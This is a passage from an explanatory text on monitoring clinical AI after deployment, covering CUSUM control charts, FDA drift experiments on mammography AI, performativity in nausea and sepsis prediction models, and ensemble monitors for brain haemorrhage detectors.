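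*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online textbook, gives an example with seven random values drawn from a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, then eight more drawn after the average has risen by 1.3 standard deviations. None of the fifteen values crosses a Shewhart limit. The CUSUM, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, is at 0.14 after the seventh value and then rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so it signals at the fifth value after the change.

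The textbook also gives the average run lengths of both charts.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM would take about eight weeks to detect the rise to 13% in the Grampian example, instead of the Shewhart chart's seven months, and would raise slightly fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for large jumps, so many users run both.

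The best k is half the shift that the user wants to detect. With that choice, as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects the shift faster on average. The user therefore has to decide in advance how large a change matters, which is a clinical question. (A third design, the exponentially weighted moving average or EWMA, averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) considers it more convenient than the CUSUM. In the textbook's figures, the two detect a shift of one standard deviation equally fast.)

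### From factories to operating theatres

The statistician E. S. Page published the CUSUM in 1954 for industrial quality control. Surgeons treat different patients, so a plain CUSUM of their results may signal a change in the patient mix instead of a change in the surgery, as *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* explains. Steiner and colleagues therefore adjusted each step for the patient's risk before the operation, so that the death of a low-risk patient raises the sum more than the death of a high-risk one. Statisticians often test such charts on data from 6,994 heart operations performed at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, which *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* describes.

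Many hospitals used a simpler display that plots the running difference between expected and actual deaths. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared this display with the risk-adjusted CUSUM in simulations and found that the CUSUM detected changes better. They recommend that anyone who prefers the simpler display run a CUSUM in the background to generate the alarms.

### The FDA's experiments

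*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments. The first simulated daily performance figures by drawing them from a normal distribution whose mean dropped from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the second, a small neural network classified artificial data, and its AUC fell by the same amount.

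The third used real mammograms from the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset, collected at four American hospitals. The researchers selected one examination from each of 12,800 women without cancer and ran the winning model from a public mammography AI competition. For 60 simulated days, the model read 100 unaltered examinations a day. For the next 60 days, it read images altered by a median filter, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the middle value of those around it. This simulated a clinic starting to clean up its images before sending them to the AI. The filter raised the model's specificity from 0.837 to 0.876. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random selections.

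| Experiment | k | h | Average delay, days | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drop, 0.86 to 0.83 | 0.6 | 4 | 26.5 | 404 |
| Simulated drop, 0.86 to 0.83 | 0.6 | 5 | 37.2 | 1,251 |
| Simulated drop, 0.86 to 0.83 | 1 | 4 | 184 | 8,197 |
| Filtered mammograms | 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| Filtered mammograms | 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| Filtered mammograms | 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |

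The two changes are similar in size, three or four percentage points, but the chart found the filter's effect in days and the simulated drop in weeks. Detection speed depends on the size of the change relative to the daily scatter. The simulated drop was 0.6 standard deviations, while the filter moved specificity by about 1.6. Setting k at 1 is a poor choice for a drop of only 0.6, and it stretched the delay to half a year.

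The results for the filtered mammograms may be somewhat optimistic. With 100 examinations a day, each counted once, the standard deviation of specificity should be 0.037, but the published value is 0.025, perhaps because the researchers calculated specificity per image. At 0.037, a chart with h = 4 would take about eight days to detect the change instead of three. The false-alarm intervals are also extrapolated, because each run had only 60 days before the change. The figure of 14,979 days is based on about four false alarms in 60,000 simulated days, and for k = 0.5 and h = 5 the textbook value is 465 days instead of 990.

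In the AUC experiment, raising h from 4 to 5 hardly lengthened the interval between false alarms (from 468 to 474 days), whereas it tripled the interval in the first experiment. A likely reason is that daily AUC values do not exactly follow a bell curve, and unusually bad days are more common than the theory assumes.

The filter raised specificity, which a clinic might welcome, but its effect on sensitivity could not be measured because the experiment included no women with cancer; the data set had too few of them. If the filter lowered everyone's scores, the model would also miss more cancers. In the bell-curve model used for London, with an assumed AUC of 0.92, the same shift would reduce sensitivity from 84% to 80%.

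In July 2026 Prathapan and colleagues reported a further study on the Emory data that charted the test negativity rate, which is the share of examinations that the AI calls negative and can be tracked without diagnoses. When the rate shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart signalled within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. With 40 examinations a day, they expected almost no false alarms in 60 days. However, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations is large at a site that small. If the AI normally calls 84% of examinations negative, the daily rate at 40 examinations a day has a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, so the shift is almost nine points.

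*AIM-CU*, by the FDA research division DIDSR, describes the FDA team's free program of the same name. The user chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the program calculates suitable chart settings and how long they would take to detect a change of a given size. It then charts the hospital's own values from a spreadsheet, which takes a few seconds on an ordinary computer. The FDA does not guarantee the program's reliability, and using it brings no advantage in regulatory decisions. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research programme with three projects, one of which is monitoring drift.

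### A chart for Grampian's recall rate

The following calculation, which neither the FDA nor the Grampian researchers made, charts the AI's recalls one woman at a time to avoid waiting for a daily or monthly rate. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the standard weights for yes-or-no results like these.

Suppose the AI normally recalls 11% of women and the service wants to detect a rise to 20%. A recall is 0.20 / 0.11 = 1.82 times as likely if the rate has risen, and a non-recall is 0.80 / 0.89 = 0.90 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios for successive women would measure the evidence for a rise. Their logarithms can simply be added, so

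w = ln(0.20 / 0.11) = +0.598 for each recall

w = ln(0.80 / 0.89) = −0.107 for each non-recall

The two weights balance at a recall rate of 15.1%, which serves as the reference value. The sum tends to rise when the recall rate is above this value and fall when it is below. With a limit of h = 7, the chart signals once the results since the last reset are about 1,100 (e⁷) times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one.

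After the software upgrade, Mia recalled roughly 30% of women. The average step is then 0.3 × 0.598 − 0.7 × 0.107, or about 0.105, and the sum passes 7 after some 67 women. If the rate had risen only to 20%, it would take about 200. At the normal rate, the average step is −0.029, and an approximation by the statistician Abraham Wald gives the interval between false alarms:

(e⁷ − 7 − 1) / 0.029 ≈ 37,000 women

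The real interval is somewhat longer because the formula ignores how far the sum overshoots the limit.

The whole region screens 67 women in one working day and 37,000 in two years. But the upgrades came at different times. With only one of the five X-ray units upgraded, the pooled recall rate would be about 14.8%, just below the balance point, and a pooled chart would take about 900 women, or two and a half weeks, to signal. A separate chart for the upgraded unit would signal within a week. Each of the five charts would raise a false alarm about every ten years, so the service would still have one about every two years.

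A chart for detecting falls in the recall rate is slower because recalls are already rare. In a chart designed to detect a halving of the rate to 5.5%, each recall subtracts 0.693 from the sum and each non-recall adds 0.060. The sum would reach 7 after about 380 women.

### Charting missed cancers instead

The same method works for missed cancers, but the chart then updates once per cancer instead of once per woman. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, it adds 0.693 for each cancer the AI missed and subtracts 0.118 for each one it flagged. With the limit lowered to 4 for faster detection, a false alarm occurs about every 1,350 cancers, or every nine years in Grampian.

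| Measure | Change | Results needed | Women screened | Time in Grampian, including wait for diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recalls | 11% to 30% | 67 women | 67 | 1 day |
| Sensitivity, screen-detected cancers | 90% to 80% | 90 cancers | 11,300 | 10 months |
| Sensitivity, all cancers within 39 months | 54% to 44% | 200 cancers | 11,600 | 4 years |

The last row uses the cancer rate that Kelly and colleagues measured in London. In the four years before the chart signalled, the AI would have failed to flag about 120 more cancers than if it had not degraded. If the fault affected only one of the five X-ray units, just collecting 90 screen-detected cancers would take about three years.

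A lower h would reduce the number of cancers needed, but not the label delay.

### When the baseline is wrong

These calculations assume that the service knows its normal recall rate exactly. In practice it estimates the rate from past data, and small errors have large effects. If the service estimates 11% but the true rate is 12%, the interval between false alarms drops from 37,000 women to about 10,000. An error of that size is quite likely when the estimate is based on 1,000 women, because its standard error is one percentage point.

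The textbook describes a remedy by Gandy and Kvaløy. A computer draws many new samples from the baseline data, finds the limit that each would require, and picks a limit wide enough for 90% of them. In an example with 100 baseline values, this widened the limits of an EWMA chart from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations and slowed detection only slightly.

A wider limit doesn't help if the AI was already faulty during the baseline period. A service that had started its chart after the Grampian upgrade would have treated a recall rate of 30% as normal. Prathapan and colleagues say the system must be working properly while the hospital measures the baseline, but a chart can't establish that. The hospital needs confirmed diagnoses, for example from an audit sample.

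### Changing and overlapping patients

The patient mix also changes, as when an emergency department sees more pneumonia in winter. For predictable changes, Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected value of each observation and charting only the difference between the observed and expected values.

Risk adjustment does this patient by patient. Let p be the expected chance that the AI flags a patient of this age and sex, and suppose the chart should detect a doubling of the odds. Then

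w = ln(2 / (1 + p)) if the AI flags the patient

w = −ln(1 + p) if it does not

A flag adds more when it is less expected. It adds 0.64 for a patient with p = 5% and 0.36 for a patient with p = 40%. A non-flag subtracts 0.05 and 0.34, respectively.

The false-alarm rate of a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart still depends on the patient mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 patient mixes based on heart-surgery data and found that false alarms became more frequent as the average risk fell. A hospital whose patient mix changes may have to recalculate the chart's control limits.

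Adjusting for age is reasonable because older women have more cancer, so a good AI should flag more of them. But adjusting for the X-ray machine's software version would have hidden the Grampian fault, because the model would have predicted more recalls on version 1.8.

A model that outputs risks already provides an expected value for each patient. The CUSUM in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses these values to detect whether and when a model loses its calibration.

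CUSUM charts also assume that successive results are independent, but in hospitals the same patient often has several scans. In the extreme case where everyone in the Grampian example had two scans and the AI always gave both the same result, each patient would move the sum by a double step, so false alarms would occur about every 2,000 scans instead of every 37,000. The FDA team avoided this problem by using one examination per woman. A hospital can do the same, or set its limits by running simulations on its own past data, including repeat scans.

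### Three thousand charts

Suppose a health system uses 20 AI tools at 30 sites and tracks five measures for each tool at each site, which makes 3,000 charts. If each chart gets one new value a day, Shewhart charts would raise about eight false alarms a day and CUSUM charts with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would raise more than six, so staff would soon stop investigating the alarms.

Raising the limit is surprisingly effective, as a standard approximation for values on a bell curve shows.

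| Limit h | Interval between false alarms on one chart | False alarms a year on 3,000 charts | Days to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 years | 2,350 | 10 |
| 8 | 26 years | 115 | 16 |
| 10.3 | 260 years | 12 | 21 |

Raising the limit increases the delay proportionally but the interval between false alarms exponentially, so doubling the delay reduces false alarms by a factor of about 200. The 260-year interval is theoretical, since no hospital can verify it with a year of baseline data, and a slightly wrong baseline or a few repeat scans would shorten it considerably. But even if the true interval were a tenth as long, the whole system would have only about ten false alarms a month.

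England has used CUSUM charts nationally to monitor hospital deaths. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, about one alert in five could be due to chance, despite high limits and adjustment for patient mix. The relative risk of death was 38% lower a month after an alert and 52% lower after six months, but it is hard to tell how much of this drop was due to the alerts. An alert tends to follow a run of bad luck, after which the death rate would usually move back toward average anyway. For the same reason, a hospital that changed an AI's threshold after a false alarm would probably see the recall rate return to normal and conclude that the change had worked.

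A British trial of CUSUM charts on commercial AI also used many charts. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two chest X-ray products on 898 stored images from one NHS trust, using a platform from Newton's Tree, a company that employs some of the researchers. They made a separate chart for each combination of product, finding (such as an enlarged aorta) and direction of change, and adjusted for age and sex. They used 5,000 simulated runs to set each limit so that a chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study.

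The charts signalled for four findings. The first product reported diffuse upper airspace opacity more often than expected, and aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta less often. The second product reported mediastinal masses more often. Neither company had updated its software. Charting 20 findings in both directions for each of two products would take 80 charts and produce four false alarms on average. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance.

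They also planned to chart a second trust, but the platform kept its raw data for only 30 days and they tried to extract it too late. In breast screening, a monitor has to keep its records for at least 39 months to compare them with interval cancers.

Adding patient groups multiplies the number of charts further. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to differences in a model's performance between groups, but describes this work as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

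### Choosing which alarms to investigate

False-discovery control limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, say to 10%. For each chart, the hospital calculates a p-value, the probability that the sum would get at least this high if the AI had not changed. It then sorts the 3,000 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.10 / 3,000. Every chart up to and including that one counts as an alarm.

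If only one chart is abnormal, it needs a p-value below 0.00003 to be flagged. If a bad update affects 60 charts, a p-value of 0.002 is enough for all of them. The method therefore suits faults that affect many sites, but detecting a fault at one small clinic still takes very strong evidence. The basic version assumes that the charts are independent or tend to move together, and that the hospital tests them only once, so daily testing requires a stricter version.

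With staged alarms, experts review only the more serious signals. At h = 5, software could check automatically whether images are missing, whether the image headers show a new machine or software version, and whether other charts for the same machine have risen too. At h = 8, a radiologist could re-read an audit sample. With 3,000 charts, radiologists would review about two false alarms a week. If the audit confirmed a fault, the hospital could change the threshold or switch the AI off.

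Switching off the AI also has risks. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which is about AI systems that check the output of other AI systems, warns that disabling a checking system that blocks unsafe output or routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard. Hospitals should therefore test the fallback before they introduce the AI.

### Tests with a guaranteed error rate

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, however high its limit h, because its sum keeps restarting from zero. Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up the same weights without resetting at zero. If the AI has not changed and the assumed normal rate is correct, the chance that this sum ever reaches h is at most e⁻ʰ. For h = 3, that is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitoring continues.

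*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that researchers have applied such tests retrospectively to the death rates in two British scandals, one over children's heart surgery in Bristol and the other over Harold Shipman, a general practitioner who murdered many of his patients.

The guarantee makes the test slow if a fault appears after a long period of good performance. In the Grampian example, a normal year would lower the sum to about −540. If the recall rate then jumped to 30%, the test would need more than 5,000 women, or 15 weeks, to reach the limit, while the CUSUM would need 67 women. A hospital could restart the test every quarter, but the guarantee would then apply to each quarter separately. With 3,000 charts and h = 3, it would allow up to 150 false alarms a quarter, and limiting them to one would require h = 8.

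## When treatment hides the errors: risk models for surgical nausea and sepsis

A control chart of missed cancers works because the cancer is already there when the AI reads the mammogram. Other hospital models predict an event that hasn't happened yet, such as vomiting after an operation. Clinicians who see the prediction may prevent the event, which makes the prediction look wrong. This effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts is called performativity.

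Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients. Clinicians treat all of them with a drug that halves the risk, and 20 events follow instead of 40. The model looks badly calibrated, although its predictions were right and helped to prevent 20 events.

The same arithmetic can make a failing model look sound. Suppose the hospital begins to admit sicker patients, whose risk without treatment is 80%, while the model still predicts 40%. The drug again halves the risk, so 40 of every 100 patients have the event and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

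A change in clinicians' habits can also look like drift. If they treat half of the original 100 patients, 30 events follow. If they then come to trust the model and treat all 100, events drop to 20, and a chart may signal a fault even though the model has not changed.

### Which patients remain informative

Untreated patients still show what happens without treatment, so a hospital could check the model on them alone. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is valid. That depends partly on the performance measure used, because clinicians mostly treat high-risk patients, so few of them remain in the untreated group.

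Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, correctly giving them a 40% risk and the other 900 a 5% risk.

| Among untreated patients | Nobody treated | 80 flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 20 |
| Events among flagged patients | 40 | 8 |
| Events among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 47% | 15% |
| Event rate among flagged patients | 40% | 40% |

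Sensitivity appears to fall sharply, but the event rate at each level of predicted risk stays the same. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration, comparing untreated patients only with others who had the same predicted risk.

This requires an assumption about why clinicians treat some patients and not others. The simpler assumption, conditional exchangeability, is that among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. The hospital can relax this slightly by comparing patients who also share other characteristics, such as age or type of operation.

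Anaesthetists may well have information that the model lacks. Suppose they ask patients about travel sickness and treat those who suffer from it first. The untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% might then have a true risk of only 25%. The chart can still work if this 15-point gap stays constant, a second assumption called time-constant selection bias. If everyone's risk rises by ten points, the rate among the untreated rises from 25% to 35%, and the chart can detect the increase.

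The second assumption fails if anaesthetists start to rely on the model and stop asking about travel sickness. The gap might then shrink to five points, which would also raise the rate among untreated patients to 35%, even though nothing was wrong with the model. A hospital can't check either assumption from its records alone, because nobody knows how treated patients would have fared without treatment.

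### A chart for untreated patients

The chart that Feng and colleagues propose is a score-based CUSUM. Like the basic CUSUM, it adds up small deviations, but it does not require the user to choose in advance how large a change to look for. The score measures how strongly each new result suggests a change. In the simplest case, where the log-odds of the event shift by the same amount for everyone, it is the outcome minus the expected risk, and the chart plots

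C(t) = max over s of | Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) |, summing over untreated patients i = s to t

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the event and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the expected risk. Since nobody knows when a change might have begun, the chart tries every starting point s and keeps the largest total.

At an expected risk of 40%, a patient who vomits adds 0.6 to the sum and one who doesn't subtracts 0.4, so the sum has no trend if the true risk is also 40%. If the true risk rises to 60%, each patient adds 0.2 on average. The full version also multiplies each difference by the patient's predicted risk or other characteristics, which helps it detect a change concentrated in one kind of patient.

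The hospital estimates the expected risk from how often events followed similar predictions in the past. It updates the estimate as patients arrive, using data from earlier patients only, so that no patient's outcome influences the value it is compared with.

The dynamic control limit depends on which patients have gone untreated so far. A computer simulates random outcomes for those patients many times, as if nothing had changed, and sets the limit so that only a planned share of the simulated charts would have crossed it by that point. A patient at 40% risk contributes about five times as much random variation as one at 5%. If clinicians began to treat more of the high-risk patients, a fixed limit would therefore become too wide and delay the alarm.

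### What trust does to the chart

Feng and colleagues simulated low, medium and high trust by varying how steeply the chance of treatment rises with the predicted risk. If clinicians treat half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50%, these settings imply that a patient with a predicted risk of 80% goes untreated almost half the time under low trust, one time in five under medium trust, and about one time in 4,100 under high trust.

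In these simulations, the model failed mostly among the patients with the highest predicted risk, and the chart generally took longer to signal as trust rose. A rival method weighted each untreated patient by the inverse of the chance of going untreated, much like the weights in a stratified audit, so one patient could count as 4,100 and outweigh everyone else. Under high trust, this method never detected the fault, even though the researchers had given it the exact treatment probabilities, which no hospital would know.

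Clinicians' trust in the model did not slow detection in every simulation. But where it does, the monitor is slowest to detect a fault when clinicians rely on the model most, which is also when an undetected fault can do the most harm.

### Nausea after surgery during the pandemic

The researchers then tried the chart on records from 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from January 2018 to May 2019, and then left it unchanged. They used the next 200 patients as a baseline and simulated monitoring from mid-December 2019, assuming conditional exchangeability. The chart and a Bayesian method run for comparison both signalled in late 2020.

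They suggest three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients came for surgery, and many people had caught the virus. The first is a problem for the method because, if the new drug policy also changed which patients went untreated, the chart may have detected that change instead of a fault in the model.

The researchers had also allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, so one alarm is modest evidence. Nobody knows when the model's calibration began to slip, so the delay before the alarm is unknown. Clinicians had not seen these predictions, so the example tests the chart only on treatment decisions made without the model's influence.

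A version that the researchers kept retraining raised no alarm from October 2020 onwards, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still close to guessing. The chart monitors only calibration, and a model that gave every patient the average risk would be well calibrated but useless. A hospital using this chart therefore needs to check separately how well the model ranks patients.

### Six procedures for a readmission model

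*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team, compares several monitors using the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge or sends the patient home without one.

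The monitor can check one of three criteria. The first is the average share of correct predictions, calculated separately for patients the model predicts will return and those it predicts will not. The second is the same share within chosen groups of patients. The third is whether the predicted risks are overconfident, meaning too close to 0% or 100%, in any group. The data can come from ordinary practice or from an experiment in which the hospital randomises the follow-up appointments. This makes six procedures, each with its own assumptions.

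| Criterion | Clinicians choose | Hospital randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness | No unrecorded reasons for treatment; every patient has some chance of either option | Every patient has some chance of either option |
| Correctness within groups | The same | The same |
| Overconfident risks | No unrecorded reasons for treatment | None |

When clinicians choose, the first two criteria also require a study before monitoring starts, to learn whom clinicians tend to treat.

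The team tested the procedures in twelve simulated scenarios, with a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. After patient 500, the risk of readmission rose by 10% or 20%. The rise affected the whole population, a group the monitor already tracked, or a group whose definition in the monitor was wrong. Within the affected population, it applied either to patients with a follow-up appointment or to those without one.

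Of the six procedures, those that checked for overconfident risk estimates were consistently the best at detecting the change, especially when it was small or confined to a group. The ranking of the other two criteria depended on how many patients were affected. A seventh, naive procedure ignored the effect of treatment, and its detection speed was erratic. It was the fastest when the whole population changed, but only because treatment had already made the model look worse before the change occurred. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

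Randomising sped up detection when the fault affected patients with follow-up appointments, because the monitor then had data from more of them, but slowed detection when the fault affected other patients. It made little difference to the overconfidence check, so Feng and colleagues consider running that check on ordinary data a reasonable choice for this model.

The criterion that performed best is also the strictest, so the comparison is not entirely even. An alarm may mean that the model has always been slightly miscalibrated for a small group, which the hospital would have to fix before starting the chart. The results also come only from simulations. In practice, clinicians have unrecorded reasons for their treatment decisions, which would bias all three procedures that use ordinary data.

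### Withholding the prediction at random

A hospital can remove the model's influence without randomising treatment. The software computes a risk for every patient but hides it from clinicians in a small random share of cases, so they treat those patients on their own judgement.

The hidden cases show how well the predictions match outcomes when they haven't affected care. Because predictions were hidden at random, comparing these patients with the rest also shows whether displaying the prediction helps. The hidden cases don't show the risk without treatment, because an anaesthetist may give the drug anyway.

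Suppose a health system performs 20,000 operations a year, the model flags one patient in five at a 40% risk of vomiting, and the hospital hides 5% of the predictions. Clinicians then don't see the flags for 200 patients a year. Detecting a rise in these patients' true risk from 40% to 50% takes about 151 of them, or nine months, by the sample-size formula used for London. If the drug halves the risk and clinicians treat none of the 200 without the flag, hiding the predictions causes 40 extra cases of vomiting a year. Clinicians would treat some of these patients anyway, so the actual number would be lower.

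Clinicians who see 95% of the predictions may also learn what the model tends to flag, and act on it when the prediction is hidden. Randomising by clinician or ward reduces this problem but requires more patients. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (2018) describes a trial of this kind for another surgical-nausea model, using a version meant only to assist anaesthetists. It also describes a before-and-after study of a version that included instructions for them, which had very different results. The two studies also differed in design, so the wording may not fully explain the difference, but a hospital that redesigns an alert should expect its effect on outcomes to change.

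The ethical objection is that the hospital conceals information it believes would help a patient in order to test software. One reply is that the patient gets the care everyone received before the hospital bought the model. Another is that nobody knows whether the model still helps, and if it has started to mislead clinicians, the patients at risk are the 95% whose predictions are shown. These replies are persuasive for nausea, which is unpleasant but passes, but much weaker when a missed warning could mean death and there is good evidence that the warnings work. The hospital could always show clinicians the highest risks, but it would then learn nothing about the patients for whom errors matter most.

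### Sepsis alerts and the clinician's head start

The best-studied example of these problems is a sepsis model from Epic Systems. The model gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

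Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model in 2021 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. When Epic developed the model, it dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict what clinicians had already noticed.

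Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They calculated the same model's accuracy in three ways, using 77,582 stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerted patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
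| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, 5% of alerted patients had sepsis, the same as among all patients, so an alert was no better than picking a patient at random. The model's inputs include antibiotic orders, so its score rises once a clinician suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a test or treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. A monitor that counted every prediction would have reported a healthy 0.87 indefinitely.

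The 0.47 may slightly understate the model's accuracy. The evaluation used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off, and a longer stay gives the score more chances to rise. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while the others stayed for 86. Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had used the model in clinical practice and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. That is possible even with poor early accuracy, for instance if alerts prompt clinicians to complete care they have already started.

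### Alerts in 24 hospitals

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the same version before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Between the third week before and the third week after, alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although inpatient numbers fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

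A control chart could have given an earlier warning if it had plotted the share of patients with an alert rather than the number of alerts. With the published weekly figures up to the first case as a baseline, the share crosses a three-standard-deviation limit one week after the first case, at 10.6%. The number of alerts that week was normal, at 911 a day, because patient numbers were falling as the share rose. The alert count barely crosses its own limit a week later.

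Neither number shows whether the alerts were right, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and even an accurate model would have flagged a larger share of them.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each health system can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently alongside it. Counting only predictions made before clinicians had recognised sepsis lowered the new version's AUC slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

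But the new version's alerts were live, and they can influence who counts as having sepsis. The study's definition requires signs of organ failure plus an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Suppose 15 of 100 alerted patients have sepsis, and the alerts prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics for ten others whose organs are failing for another reason. The share of alerted patients recorded as having sepsis would rise from 15% to 25%, making the model look more accurate than it is. With nausea, treatment had the opposite effect and made a good model look bad.

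Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but are reassured that recorded sepsis rates did not change and that the new alerts replaced old ones in the same workflow. They write that testing both versions silently would have been better, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, which is a practical example of the ethical objection to withholding predictions.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, avoided this problem by running the new version silently before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 on 198,494 visits under a similar definition of sepsis. That is within the range at the four systems with live alerts, so the alerts probably did not inflate those results much, although the patients were different.

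When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test often used when clinicians suspect sepsis, the AUC dropped to 0.75. Cutting off at the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference. They also found no drift over almost six months. With about 240 sepsis cases a week, they could measure each week's AUC to within roughly 0.03, so they would have detected a large fall. The AUC varied more with the definition of sepsis than it did over those months. For the same scores and patients, it was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions, so a hospital that switched definitions could mistake the difference for a change in the model.

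An accurate alert can still come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the official onset of sepsis. At one of the four health systems, the median correct alert came 1.9 hours before onset.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

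### When the problem applies to scans

Most imaging AI looks for disease that is already present, so treatment can't change the right answer. The AI's flag can still affect whether anyone finds the disease, because doctors investigate flagged scans more thoroughly. This causes the same verification bias that affects audits. In the readmission study, Feng and colleagues describe this bias as perhaps one of the earliest known types of performativity.

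Suppose 200 patients have a small lung cancer and the AI has failed so badly that it flags half of all scans at random, including those of 100 of these patients. Doctors order further scans and biopsies for the flagged patients and find 90 of their cancers within a year, but find only 40 of the other 100. The hospital's records then show 130 cancers, 90 of them flagged, which gives a sensitivity of 69% when the true figure is 50%.

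Performativity in the full sense arises when an imaging model predicts future disease, such as a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. If women at high predicted risk take a preventive drug, some of the predicted cancers never develop, just as treatment prevents some predicted nausea. If they have extra scans instead, doctors find cancers earlier, and the model looks better than it is, at least for a few years. A programme could measure such a model fairly by offering the same extra scans to a random sample of women at low predicted risk.

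## Monitoring without confirmed diagnoses: brain haemorrhage detectors

AI that looks for bleeding on head CT scans avoids the main problem of the nausea and sepsis models, because any bleeding is already there when the patient is scanned. But hospitals can rarely afford to have experts re-read many scans. They can instead compare the AI's results with those of other models or with the radiologist's report, or look for changes in the images it receives.

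### Five models vote on each scan

A commercial detector usually gives the hospital little more than a yes or no. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that Stanford University built for such products. This ensemble monitoring model consists of five neural networks with different architectures, all trained to detect brain haemorrhage. Each network classifies the scan, and the monitor counts how many of the five results match the detector's.

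The count determines a confidence category. When the detector reports a bleed, confidence rises if all five networks agree, stays the same if three or four do, and falls if two or fewer do. When the detector reports no bleed, confidence falls only if all five disagree. The team chose these cut-offs with radiologists' advice, after checking the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement.

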